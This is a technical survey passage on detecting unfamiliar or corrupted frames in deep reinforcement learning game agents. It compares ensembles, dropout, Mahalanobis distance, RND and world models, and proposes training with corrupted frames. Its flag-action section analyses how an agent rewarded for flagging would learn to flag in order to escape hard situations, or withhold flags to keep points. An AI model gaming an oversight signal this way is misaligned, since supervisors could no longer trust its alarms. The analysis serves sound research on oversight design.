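Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that the ensemble is better on every type of corruption. That holds for the best result within each type, but the ensemble's advantage is clear only on blur and pixelation. On both kinds of noise, DropConnect was ahead at the mildest strength, and the two methods were close at the higher strengths.

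Stronger noise was easier to detect, but stronger blur and pixelation were harder for both methods. This may be because Pong's ball is only a few pixels across. Heavy blur may erase it and leave a nearly empty frame on which all the networks give similar values. The agent can't play from such a frame, so a disagreement score would be lowest where an alarm is most useful. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents.

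The results varied very little between trials, which the researchers took as a sign that they are reproducible. But the ensemble's AUROC on pixelated frames was the same in all five trials, 0.823 at one pixelation strength and 0.634 at the other. Pixelation involves no randomness, so this suggests that each trial reran the same trained ensemble. If so, the small spread does not indicate how a newly trained ensemble would perform.

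Ensembles did best overall in the benchmark, but their advantage also depends on the task. On Pendulum, a control task in which the agent swings up a pole, dropout's best AUROC was 0.727, higher than the ensemble's 0.619. On CartPole, another control task, the ensemble had the highest single result, 0.993, when the pole was four times its normal length. Averaged over five trials with that change, however, the ensemble scored 0.883, close to DropConnect's 0.880.

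#### Changed graphics in Doom

Sharma's bachelor's thesis, *Out of Distribution Detection in a DQN using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, which Valdenegro-Toro supervised, found the reverse order. Sharma trained agents on the basic scenario of VizDoom, where the agent has to kill a monster by the opposite wall of a square room and can move left, move right or shoot. The training graphics came from Freedoom, a free replacement for the original game files, and the test graphics came from Doom 2. The room and the rules stayed the same, but the walls, floor and monster looked different.

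The dropout agent's value estimates varied slightly more on the new graphics, with an average standard deviation of 10.2 against 8.3 on the familiar ones, and the AUROC was 0.68. The five-member ensemble failed as a detector because its standard deviation was much higher on familiar frames, averaging 168.6 against 20.0 on unfamiliar ones. The thesis gives its AUROC as 0.0009 in one place and 0.09 in another, and either figure means that familiar frames nearly always had the higher score. Reversing the score would have produced an excellent detector, but discovering this would have required unfamiliar frames to test on.

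Sharma leaves the cause open but notes that rewards did not converge when the ensemble's members were trained independently. Networks whose value estimates haven't converged will disagree even on familiar frames, so the problem may be the training rather than the use of an ensemble. A quick kill is worth nearly 100 points in this scenario, yet with the original graphics the ensemble averaged 6.1 and the dropout agent −12.3. Neither had learned the game well, so the study is weak evidence against ensembles of competent agents.

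The comparison also mixes the effect of changed graphics with the effect of time within an episode. The dropout agent's familiar episodes ended within 71 steps, while its failed episodes with unfamiliar graphics ran for up to 300, so many of the unfamiliar frames came from late in an episode, where there were no familiar frames to compare them with.

The average value of the chosen action fell much more clearly than the disagreement rose, from 72.6 to 10.8 for the dropout agent and from 84.2 to 8.9 for the ensemble. A low value might therefore have been a better sign of an unfamiliar frame in this case. It is flawed as a general OOD score, though, because the value should also be low on a familiar frame where the agent is about to lose.

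These tests suggest that an ensemble of well-trained networks is a reasonable baseline and that dropout is unreliable. They also show that researchers should check the score on clean frames before relying on it. Variance that stays large on familiar frames after training, as in the Doom ensemble, is a warning sign that researchers can spot without any unfamiliar data.

### Distance in the network's features

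The layer before the output of a DQN or PPO network contains a list of numbers, often 512 in Atari agents, that summarize the frame. The network uses these numbers, called features, to choose an action. MDX, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, measures how far a frame's features are from those of familiar frames.

To fit the detector, the researchers first have the trained agent play clean episodes. They record the feature vector f of each frame and group the vectors by action, so that frames on which the agent moved left form one cloud and those on which it moved right form another. Each cloud *c* has a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how the features vary individually and together. The method assumes that each cloud is Gaussian, so the logarithm of its density at f is −½ D² plus terms that don't depend on the frame, where D² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c) is the squared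 Mahalanobis distance. A larger distance means that the frame is less probable under that cloud. A frame is suspicious if it is far from even the nearest cloud.

The covariance matters because some features normally vary more than others. Suppose two uncorrelated features have means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Frames with features (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16, because the second frame is four standard deviations from the mean on the second feature. If the two features are Gaussian, only 5% of familiar frames should have a squared distance above 5.99, so a detector with that threshold would flag the second frame. With more features, the 5% threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features.

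The same algebra shows why action probabilities can miss an unfamiliar frame. If all clouds share one covariance matrix Σ, then by Bayes' rule the probability of action *c* given the features is proportional to the action's overall frequency times exp(−½ M_c²), where M_c is the Mahalanobis distance. Expanding M_c² gives fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. The first term is the same for every action, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The remaining terms are linear in f, so the probabilities have the same form as those from the last layer and softmax of a PPO policy. But the cancelled term is the one that grows whenever the features move far out in any direction. A frame can therefore be extremely distant from everything in training and still produce ordinary action probabilities, even though its Mahalanobis distance is large.

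#### Robust and conformal versions

A few odd frames in the supposedly clean data can spoil the fit. For example, if a single feature has nine values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, adding one stray value of 20 raises the mean to 2 and the standard deviation to about 6.1. A new frame with a value of 10 is ten standard deviations from the mean of the nine good values, but only 1.3 under the contaminated fit, so the detector would miss it. The robust version of the distance uses estimates of the mean and covariance that resist such outliers. A standard method is to search for the most tightly clustered subset of frames, perhaps three quarters of the total, and fit the Gaussian to that subset.

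Robust estimates can cause false alarms, because an unusual but legitimate situation, such as the last few bricks in Breakout, may fall outside the tight subset. The robust version therefore seems most useful when the fitting data contain anomalies, as in the experiments Zhang and colleagues ran with outliers present during training.

The conformal version sets the threshold without assuming that the clouds are Gaussian. It computes the distances of *n* clean frames held out from the fit and counts the number, *k*, that are at least as large as the new frame's distance. The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 clean frames, three of which have distances at least as large as the new one, the p-value is 0.04, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag the frame. The rate holds for any shape of cloud, provided that the new familiar frames and the held-out ones come from the same conditions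 and their order carries no information. The second condition is doubtful for successive game frames.

#### Atari tests and weak points

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests the plain and robust distances on Atari games with noise, adversarial changes (small ones computed to mislead the network) and frames from another environment, and reports that the detectors were effective. Zhang and colleagues later extended the tests to control tasks and simulated driving. Müller and colleagues considered some shifts too easy, including frames from another game and heavy static, so this success is little guide to how the detectors would handle subtler changes, such as recoloured cars in Freeway. The adversarial frames are more interesting because they can look almost normal to a person yet change the network's features a lot.

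Calculating the distance takes little computation, because the agent has already computed the features and the detector only has to multiply them by one stored matrix per action. Fitting the detector requires a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries, and the detector cannot invert it unless it has more than 512 frames for that action. A good Freeway agent hardly ever moves down, so there may be too few frames for that action. Researchers can compress the features to a few dozen dimensions or share one covariance matrix across actions, but either change makes the fit cruder.

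Fitting a single Gaussian to the features for each action may also describe the game poorly. In Breakout, an agent may move left whether the wall is full or has three bricks left, and whether the ball is near or far. These frames may share little besides the action, so their features may form several separate clusters. The Gaussian would cover the empty space between the clusters, and the detector would treat unfamiliar frames whose features fall there as ordinary.

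A more basic problem is that the features are learned for choosing actions. If the agent has learned to ignore the background, a new background may leave the features almost unchanged and the distance small. Missing this change does no harm if the agent's play is also unaffected. The danger is that the network may also filter out a new object that matters, such as a new kind of enemy, because nothing in training required it to respond to that shape.

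### Novelty scores from additional networks

Random network distillation (RND) began as a way to make agents explore by rewarding them for reaching new states. It uses a network with fixed random weights, the prior, which maps a frame to an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network, the distiller, is trained to reproduce those numbers on the frames the agent meets. The usual score for a frame s is the squared difference ‖d(s) − p(s)‖² between the distiller's output d(s) and the prior's output p(s). This score should be low for familiar frames and high for frames unlike any the distiller was trained on.

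In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) adapted RND to monitor an agent after training. They used the version of Breakout in Meta Arcade, a set of configurable arcade games, rather than the Atari version. They trained a PPO agent for 20 million steps on a black background, and trained the distiller alongside it on the PPO network's extracted features. Both RND networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, so they add a modest amount of computation per frame. At test time, they changed the background to six shades of grey, ranging from 15 to 90 on the brightness scale.

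Selby and Staley compared plain RND's average scores over 100 episodes for each background shade, but the distributions overlapped too much to be useful. They suspected that the distiller's predictions stayed accurate on backgrounds close to black because it extrapolated too well, so they replaced the prior's output p with sin(βp). With β = 3, a change of about 1 in p takes the sine through half a cycle, so a distiller that has fitted the curve on familiar frames is unlikely to extrapolate it correctly to unfamiliar ones.

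The modified version separated the shades much better, although the darkest grey was still difficult. But the researchers tried eight values of β between 1 and 10 and chose 3 because it gave the best separation on these same backgrounds. They didn't then test it on a change they hadn't used to choose β, so 3 might be a bad choice for static or a new sprite. Selby and Staley acknowledge that they could pick β only because they knew the change in advance, and that real changes may be impossible to predict.

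Their score, at least as they define it, averages the differences between the two networks' outputs without squaring them, so positive and negative errors can cancel out. This may have contributed to the poor result for plain RND, and a corruption-trained agent should be tested against the squared version as well. They also give no game scores for the changed backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the agent needed an alarm at all.

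#### Predicting the next frame

RND scores the current observation, so it can detect altered physics only if the change is visible in the stack of recent frames. A world model predicts the next observation from recent observations and the agent's action. Its simplest OOD score is the prediction error, ‖s′ − ŝ′‖², where s′ is the real next observation and ŝ′ is the predicted one. If the ball in Breakout starts moving at twice its normal speed, the model predicts the wrong position and the error rises sharply.

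Most modern world models predict a compressed description of the next frame instead of every pixel. They compute one probability distribution over this description before the frame arrives, p, and a second one after it, q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, Σ q(z) log (q(z)/p(z)), summed over the possible descriptions z, measures how much the real frame changed the prediction. Agents that learn to play inside a world model already compute this quantity during training, so obtaining it takes almost no extra work. A DQN or PPO agent needs a separate world model, which may take as much effort to train as the agent.

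Prashant and colleagues apply the same principle with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild transitions like those in training. They treat a badly rebuilt transition as evidence of OOD and use a conformal threshold to decide when to raise the alarm. Haider and colleagues' detector, PEDM, belongs to the same family, and its result on miniature Breakout suggests that prediction errors can work for detection in a game.

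The main difficulty is randomness in the game. A model that predicts a single next frame will often be wrong about a monster that turns at random, even in a familiar situation. A model that predicts a distribution over frames can allow for this, but only if it has learned the probabilities correctly. A second problem is that persistent corruption may become predictable. When a grey patch covers part of the screen, the prediction error is large on the first affected frame. After that, the patch is also in the model's input, so a model that has learned to copy unchanging parts of the screen will predict it correctly. An operator who joins after the patch has appeared might therefore see no alarm, whereas a detector that scores each frame separately could still flag any later frame.

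### What the game tests found

A detector trained on corrupted frames should be compared with several of these methods on the same agent and the same held-out shifts. The comparison should include at least entropy and Mahalanobis distance, because neither changes how the agent learns. An ensemble is a more demanding comparison, and it should have a computing budget similar to that of the corruption training.

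The published figures can't replace that comparison because the tests below differ in game, shift and definition of "familiar". A higher number in one row is therefore not a reason to prefer that row's method. The table leaves out the control tasks.

| Method | Access needed | Game | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the final policy, Sedlmeier and colleagues | Action probabilities | CoinRun | New levels after training on four | Median AUROC 0.63 |
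| Entropy after one update, Sedlmeier and colleagues | Snapshot from early training | CoinRun | New levels after training on four | Median AUROC 0.74 |
| DropConnect, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Agent trained with DropConnect; repeated passes | Pong | Noise, blur, pixelation | Average AUROC 0.558 to 0.815 |
| Ensemble, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Several trained networks | Pong | Noise, blur, pixelation | Average AUROC 0.634 to 0.897 |
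| Dropout, Sharma | Agent trained with dropout; repeated passes | VizDoom | New walls, floor and monster | AUROC 0.68 |
| Ensemble, Sharma | Five trained networks | VizDoom | New walls, floor and monster | AUROC below 0.1; score reversed |
| Mahalanobis distance, Zhang and colleagues | Internal features; clean frames for fitting | Atari games | Noise, adversarial changes, another environment | Effective, according to the researchers |
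| Plain RND, Selby and Staley | Internal features; distiller trained with the agent | Meta Arcade Breakout | Grey background | Poor separation |
| RND with a sine, Selby and Staley | Internal features; distiller trained with the agent | Meta Arcade Breakout | Grey background | Better separation, after tuning on the same shift |

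## Training the agent on synthetically corrupted frames

Training an agent only on clean frames does not encourage its network to preserve the visual details that distinguish unfamiliar frames. Outlier exposure adds training examples labelled as unfamiliar, so that the network learns to respond to them differently. The method and most of the evidence for it come from image classification. Very few tests on game agents have been published, so the claims about games below are mostly inferences from how DQN and PPO work.

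### Outlier exposure in image classification

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took trained image classifiers and trained them a little further on two sets of images. One set contained the usual labelled images. The other contained unrelated photographs, on which the classifier should give every class the same probability. The loss, averaged over the images, was

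−log f_y(x) + λ H(U; f(x′)).

Here f_y(x) is the probability of the correct class for a familiar image x, and x′ is an outlier. H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution. With K classes it equals −(1/K) Σ log f_c(x′), which is lowest when each class has probability 1/K. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. After training, the detector still treats a low maximum class probability as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

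The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers, so the classifiers could not score well just by memorizing the training outliers. The table gives averages over ten runs. The false-alarm rate is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers.

| Classifier's training images | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
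| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 1.000 | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Photographs, 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These improvements are large, and the training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. For example, using natural photographs as training outliers made the house-number classifier better at detecting emojis and letters.

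Variety among the outliers mattered more than the number of images. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to ten classes of outlier from CIFAR-100, its average AUPRC was 0.785. It was 0.851 with 30 classes and 0.853 with 50. A set of 50,000 photographs worked almost as well as a much larger one.

Their result with noise is discouraging for anyone who plans to corrupt game frames. When they distorted the classifier's own training images with noise and used these as outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. Images from a generative network trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, while real photographs raised it to 0.972.

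Synthetic outliers can still be useful. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes inserting irregular regions made with Perlin noise, a smooth random texture, into laser scans, and reports that their variety provides a rich training signal. The failure with noisy photographs therefore seems to be evidence against uniform, easily recognized corruption more than against synthetic outliers in general.

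Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at handling mild changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with outlier exposure and one without. The exposed classifier detected most new kinds of object better, but its accuracy fell by over 10% on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The paper attributes this drop to training the network to be uncertain on a wide range of inputs. A Freeway agent might similarly become unable to keep playing when the cars are a slightly different colour.

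### The procedure for a game agent

Designers of an image classifier can download millions of photographs to use as outliers. The nearest equivalent for a Breakout agent is frames from other games, but these look so different from Breakout that the network could learn to detect them from obvious differences alone. A corrupted Breakout frame can keep the ball, paddle and bricks in place and alter only one patch. The program that corrupts the frames can also record which ones it altered, so nobody has to label them by hand.

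One training step, followed by an occasional check, goes like this:

1. Let the agent play as usual and draw a batch of clean observations from the collected data. A DQN draws from a large store of past moves, while PPO uses its most recent play.
2. Choose some of the observations at random and corrupt copies of them. The choice has to be random because, if all corrupted copies came from late in an episode, the network might learn that a nearly empty wall of bricks means "unfamiliar".
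3. Label each corrupted observation 1 and each clean one 0. With stacked frames, a simple rule is to label the whole stack 1 if any frame in it is corrupted.
4. Compute the playing loss, which is the ordinary DQN or PPO loss, on the clean observations. The originals of the corrupted copies can take part, so no game experience goes to waste.
5. Compute the detection loss on the labelled batch.
6. Multiply the detection loss by λ, add it to the playing loss and update the network.
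7. Every so often, freeze the weights and measure detection on clean episodes and on shifts set aside for tuning. Use a further set of held-out shifts for the final test.

The detection loss is usually binary cross-entropy, −[z log d + (1 − z) log(1 − d)], where z is the label, d is the network's estimated probability that the observation is corrupted, and the logarithms are natural. Suppose 64 of the 256 frames in a batch are corrupted, and the network's estimate is 0.1 for every clean frame and 0.6 for every corrupted frame. The loss is then −log 0.9 = 0.105 for each clean frame and −log 0.6 = 0.511 for each corrupted frame, so the average is (192 × 0.105 + 64 × 0.511)/256, or about 0.207. With λ at 0.5, the detection loss would add about 0.103 to the playing loss.

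For comparison, a network that ignored the picture and always estimated 0.25, the share of corrupted frames, would have an average loss of 0.562. The corrupted frames are a quarter of the batch but account for 62% of the 0.207 loss because the network is less certain about them, so they will have a large influence on the next update.

The estimate of 0.6 also depends on how common corruption was in training. If only 1% of frames were corrupted in operation, the same evidence would give a probability of about 4% under Bayes' rule. The order of the scores would not change, so AUROC would be unaffected, but an operator shouldn't read the raw estimate as the chance of corruption.

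#### Accidental clues

A very low detection loss may mean that the network is relying on a clue unrelated to unfamiliar content. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this risk in their language experiments, where detectors were weaker when trained on outliers that had not been preprocessed like the familiar text. In a clean game frame, pixel brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, so if the program adds noise without rounding the result, the network can identify corrupted frames by their fractional values. If the program pastes in a patch after the frame has been shrunk for the agent, the edge of the patch may be sharper than anything in a normal frame.

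It therefore makes sense to corrupt the frame at full size and then pass it through the same shrinking, rounding and greyscale conversion as clean frames. Even then, nobody can include every possible problem in training, a point Zollicoffer and colleagues (2026) make about sensor input generally in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. This is why detection on held-out shifts matters much more than detection loss on the training corruption.

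### Four ways to build corruption into training

In the formulas below, s is any observation in the labelled batch, s̃ is a corrupted one, φ(s) is the list of features the agent's network computes from s, and h is a detection head that turns those features into an estimate d. L_play is the playing loss, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy above.

| Design | Training loss | Effect on how the agent plays |
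|---|---|---|
| Shared detection head | L_play + λ BCE(h(φ(s)), z) | Both losses change the features used for play |
| Detached detection head | The same, with φ(s) held constant in the detection term | None |
| Uncertainty penalty, for PPO | L_play + λ H(U; π(·\|s̃)) | Actions on corrupted frames become more random |
| Flag action | L_play, with rewards for correct flags | Flagging competes with ordinary moves |

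#### A shared detection head

The detection head can be very small. With 512 features, it can be a single linear layer with 512 weights and one constant, followed by a function that maps the result to between 0 and 1. More importantly, the detection loss also adjusts the earlier layers. If the agent has learned to ignore the background because it doesn't matter for play, this loss can make the network keep enough information about the background to detect a strange patch there.

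The same adjustment can interfere with play, because the agent now uses the same features to play and to detect corrupted frames. λ controls the balance between the two, but a value that works well for one game may work poorly for another.

The closest test of this design used image classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a confidence branch, an extra output that estimates how sure a classifier should be, to report low confidence on outliers. Compared with the branch alone, this raised AUROC from 0.869 to 0.937 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.634 to 0.906 on Tiny ImageNet, where the branch alone had done slightly worse than the classifier's ordinary probabilities (0.653). So the extra output doesn't help much by itself, and most of the gain came from the outliers. But the outliers were real photographs, and the result does not show that a branch trained on corrupted frames would do as well.

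Their loss for the branch also differs from the one above. It adds 0.5 log b(x′), where b is the estimated confidence. As b approaches zero, this term falls without limit, while the binary cross-entropy for an outlier, −log(1 − b), levels off near zero. The cross-entropy seems safer for a game agent, because the unbounded term could keep disturbing the shared features after detection is already good.

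#### A detached head

In this design, the detection loss updates only the head, so the agent's weights, actions and game score are the same as they would be without a detector. λ has little effect because it only changes how fast the head learns. Researchers can also add the head after training the agent. They can then compare, for example, twenty kinds of corruption by training a separate head for each on the same frozen agent.

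However, the head can only use information that is still in the features. If the network maps a clean frame and its corrupted copy to the same 512 numbers, any head will give both the same estimate. Connecting the head to an earlier layer may help, since less information has been filtered out there. A small separate network that takes the raw frames as input avoids the problem but requires more computation per decision.

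The detached head is also the natural control for the shared one. If both have the same design and are trained on the same corrupted frames, any difference in detection on held-out shifts comes from the shared head reshaping the agent's features. If there is no difference, the detached head is preferable because it can't harm the agent's play.

#### A penalty for being certain on corrupted frames

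A PPO policy can use the original outlier exposure loss almost unchanged, with actions in place of classes. Suppose a four-action policy gives 71% to one action and about 10% to each of the others on a corrupted frame. Its cross-entropy from the uniform distribution is 1.84. The minimum is 1.39, reached when each action gets 25%. Training moves the loss toward this minimum, and policy entropy then serves as the OOD score.

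This method needs no extra output, but it trains the agent to play at random on frames that resemble the corruption. If a grey patch covers an unimportant corner of the screen, a Breakout agent may miss a ball it could otherwise have returned. The score also has the same weakness as ordinary policy entropy, which is high on a familiar frame whenever several actions are equally good.

A different score might avoid the random play. *GAMR* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains an image classifier to give outliers high energy, where energy is −T log Σ exp(f_k/T), f_k is the raw score for class k and T is a constant. Adding the same number to every raw score changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. With T = 1, action scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 have an energy of −2.34. Subtracting 3 from each raises the energy to 0.66, but the first action still has a probability of 71%. A PPO agent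 could therefore in principle give unfamiliar frames high energy without changing its moves. This would work less well for a DQN, whose outputs estimate expected returns, because lowering them all by 3 would make every estimate wrong.

Peng and colleagues also create their outliers without corrupting any images. They find the lowest and highest value of each feature on clean data, draw random points between these limits, and keep the points that are far from the centre of every class. They use this mainly to train classifiers on data with wrong labels, but they also report better OOD detection. The method takes little compute because it skips the early layers, but this also means it can't train them to preserve signs of a corrupted frame.

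#### Making value estimates disagree

Q-learning has no action probabilities to flatten, but an ensemble can learn to disagree on corrupted data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method, UARL, for simulated control tasks and a four-legged robot. UARL trains several critics, which are networks that estimate action values. The "nominal" data come from the ordinary simulator. The "repulsive" data, on which the critics learn to disagree, come from a simulator with a changed parameter, such as the mass of a body part.

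On nominal data, the critics learn as usual. On repulsive data, each critic i has an extra loss of exp(−g_i²/2δ²), where g_i is the gap between its estimate and its own target, r + γQ_i(s′, a′). This loss falls as the gap grows, so training pushes the estimate away from its target. With δ = 1, the loss is 1 for a gap of 0, 0.61 for a gap of 1 and 0.14 for a gap of 2. The OOD score is the variance of the critics' estimates.

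The loss does not compare the critics with one another. They may move in different directions because they start from different weights, but if they all moved the same way, their variance would stay low. Danesh and colleagues based their method on an earlier supervised one that pushes each network away from a fixed reference network, and those networks could also all move the same way.

UARL also expands the set of data that counts as familiar during training. Danesh and colleagues assume a small dataset from the environment where the robot will work. If the critics' variance on this dataset is above a threshold, they widen the range of simulator settings, move the old repulsive data into the nominal set and train again. They deploy the policy once the variance falls below the threshold. They report reliable detection and improved performance, but their tests changed the physics, so the results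 provide little evidence about static on a game screen.

One of their arguments does not apply to that case. They reason that a change in the environment's parameters must change the true action values in proportion, which can make the critics' estimates disagree. When Breakout's screen fills with static but the game runs normally, the true value of moving the paddle left does not change, so any disagreement must come from how the networks process the image.

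### Rewarding the agent for raising a flag

The last design adds a "flag" button to the agent's controls. During training, the agent receives a reward of +1 for flagging a corrupted observation, −4 for flagging a clean one and 0 for not flagging. If the observation is corrupted with probability p, the expected reward for flagging is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. For example, it is 0.5 at p = 0.9 and −1 at p = 0.6.

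That calculation covers a single decision. In a game, the agent compares the value of flagging with the value of playing on, which includes the points it expects later. Suppose a flag ends the episode, perhaps because a human takes over. A Breakout agent that expects another 20 points will not flag even when it is certain that the screen is corrupted, because a correct flag earns 1 point and forfeits 20. A Pong agent that expects to lose another 10 points will flag even a clean frame, because the 4-point penalty is smaller than the loss it expects from playing on.

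The agent would therefore learn to use the flag to escape from hard situations. A human supervisor might want to know about those too, but such flags are weak evidence of whether the frame is unfamiliar. Raising the penalty does not easily correct this incentive, because it also discourages correct flags, and the right penalty depends on how much the agent stands to lose at each moment.

It works better to let the game continue after a flag and have the agent choose both a move and whether to flag at each step. Flagging then doesn't change what happens later, so the future terms cancel and the threshold returns to 0.8. But the flag is then an ordinary yes-or-no prediction. A detection head with a threshold of 0.8 could make the same decision, and it would learn from the exact label on every frame rather than by trial and error.

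Several practical details can also upset the incentives:

- DQN agents on Atari usually train with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. The −4 becomes −1, and flagging then pays above a probability of 0.5.
- Exploration presses the flag by accident. If 5% of moves are random and there are five actions, the agent flags at random about once in 100 decisions. When flags end the episode, games would last about seven seconds on average and the agent would rarely see their later stages.
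- If corruption lasts for many steps and each correct flag pays, the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. It might even seek out corruption if its own moves affect when corruption appears, so the program should choose the timing independently of the agent's actions.

The closest experimental evidence on flag actions comes from image classifiers with a reject class, an extra label meaning "none of these". Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved these classifiers, but they still detected outliers less well than ordinary classifiers trained with it. A flag action has all the difficulties of a reject class, plus others that arise because it involves future rewards. For most purposes, a detection head looks like the better choice.

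### Should the agent have to play through the corruption?

In the procedure above, the agent acts on clean frames, and only the detector sees the corrupted copies. This keeps the game data normal and needs no extra play. But the agent never practices acting on corrupted frames, so if the detector misses the corruption or flags it late, the agent may play poorly.

The alternative is to corrupt the frames the agent sees while it plays. The agent then learns to cope with a hidden ball or a noisy background, and it experiences the results of its mistakes. Learning will probably be slower, since some frames no longer contain the information needed to choose the right move. Training with noise also doesn't always improve play in noise. In versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout with noise in the game's transitions, agents trained without the noise have sometimes outperformed agents trained with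 it.

To play well, the agent should choose the same move on a frame and on its corrupted copy, as long as the copy still shows what matters for that choice. But the network's features must differ between the two frames for the detection head to recognize the corruption. Both are possible because 512 features can encode the position of the ball as well as signs of static. If the training loss forces all the features to match, the head can't distinguish the frames, so it is better to require only the action probabilities to match.

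Training the agent on frames with grey patches also makes those patches in-distribution for it. The detection head may still detect them perfectly, but many of its alarms will be for frames that the agent handles well.

Another option is to clean each frame before the agent receives it. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) does this for simulated control tasks. A separate frozen module picks one of several specialized networks to restore each corrupted frame, then blanks out everything except the body that the agent controls. On average, the agent kept 94.5% of its return on clean frames. In Breakout, this blanking would remove the ball and bricks, which the agent needs, so a version for games would have to keep every relevant object. The method also does not flag corrupted frames. Good restoration would hide the corruption from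 the agent and from any detector that reads only the restored frames, but the difference between the original and restored frames could perhaps serve as an OOD score.

### Corrupted frames in Q-learning

A DQN's target depends on the highest estimated action value in the next observation s′, so corrupting s′ can distort the learned value of a clean observation s. Suppose two actions in s′ are both worth 5, and static changes their estimates to 6 and 4. The errors average to zero, but the target uses the higher estimate, 6. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 6.94 instead of 5.95. Other targets then use this inflated value, and the error can spread to observations that were never corrupted.

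Because the corruption is synthetic, the clean version of the next state s′ is always available. If the agent must play through corrupted frames, it can train Q(s̃, a) towards the target computed from the clean s′, so that the corrupted frame s̃ gets the value of the situation it shows. If only the detector needs corrupted frames, training can leave them out of the loss that teaches the agent to play.

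Giving corrupted frames an artificially low value as a warning makes little sense in Breakout, because the agent can't steer away from static on its own screen. Such penalties are more useful when the agent's moves determine whether it reaches an unfamiliar state. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded moves, *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li et al., 2022) penalizes high values for states absent from the recordings, which leads the agent back to situations it knows.

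Artificial targets can also distort the values of clean frames. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses the effect of adding unfamiliar samples to a linear version of Q-learning. A target of zero acts like a prior belief that values are near zero, while any other target may introduce further bias. In a deep network, even a target of zero can distort clean values. If a lightly corrupted Breakout frame shares most of its features with a clean frame whose value is 5, lowering the corrupted frame's estimate will tend to lower the clean frame's too.

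#### What to keep in the replay store

The replay buffer, a DQN's store of past moves, should hold clean frames, and the program should corrupt them only when it samples them for training. Each sampled frame then gets a new corruption, which makes it harder for the network to memorize particular pictures. Storing a corrupted copy of each frame would also double the memory needed, and a million frames at the common size of 84 by 84 pixels already take about 7 gigabytes.

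Overwriting frames in the replay buffer is worse. Most programs store each frame once and assemble the stacks of four later, so one overwritten frame appears in five transitions, counting both the current and the next observation. All five would need the right label, and the clean frame would be lost.

The replay buffer can store the clean frame with the agent's move even if the agent chose that move from a corrupted frame, because Q-learning can learn from actions regardless of how they were chosen. The program needs to save the corruption's type and random seed only if it wants to reconstruct what the agent saw.

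Danesh and colleagues also adjust how often training uses each stored sample, favoring those on which the ensemble isn't yet behaving as intended. These are nominal samples on which the critics disagree and repulsive samples on which they agree. A simpler version for a detection head could train more often on the corrupted frames it misses. Hendrycks and colleagues tried something like this with difficult outliers, and detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on others, such as noise.

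Real, unlabeled faults can also get into the training data. The early version of MDX, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deletes observations that its detector flags during training and estimates the familiar distribution from a moving window of data. *ADG* (2025) instead trains a detector to separate clean from corrupted samples in recorded control data, then restores the corrupted ones with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. Deletion is particularly risky in games. When a Breakout agent first gets the ball behind the wall, the screen will look unusual, and a detector that removes such frames could stop the agent from learning one of the best strategies.

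### Corrupted frames in PPO

PPO's ratio ρ is a move's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It is meaningful only if both probabilities are computed on the same observation. Suppose the agent moved left with probability 0.5 on a clean frame, and the program later replaces that frame with a corrupted copy, on which the same policy moves left with probability 0.2. The ratio is then 0.4 before training has changed any weights, so PPO would treat the change in the image as a large change in the policy.

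Training would often exclude bad moves on corrupted frames but still use good ones. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage A, the objective is the smaller of 0.4A and 0.8A, so the update still raises the probability of moving left. With a negative advantage, the smaller value is 0.8A. It comes from the clipped term, which does not depend on the policy, so this frame contributes nothing to the update.

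There are two consistent ways to avoid this. If only the detector needs corrupted copies, they can be used in the detection loss, which has no probability ratio, and left out of PPO's loss terms. If the agent should learn to play through corruption, the frames must be corrupted while it collects data, and the program must save the exact observation and the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action. Unlike a DQN, PPO can't replace the saved observation with a clean one, although a separate network that estimates the return may use the clean frame during training.

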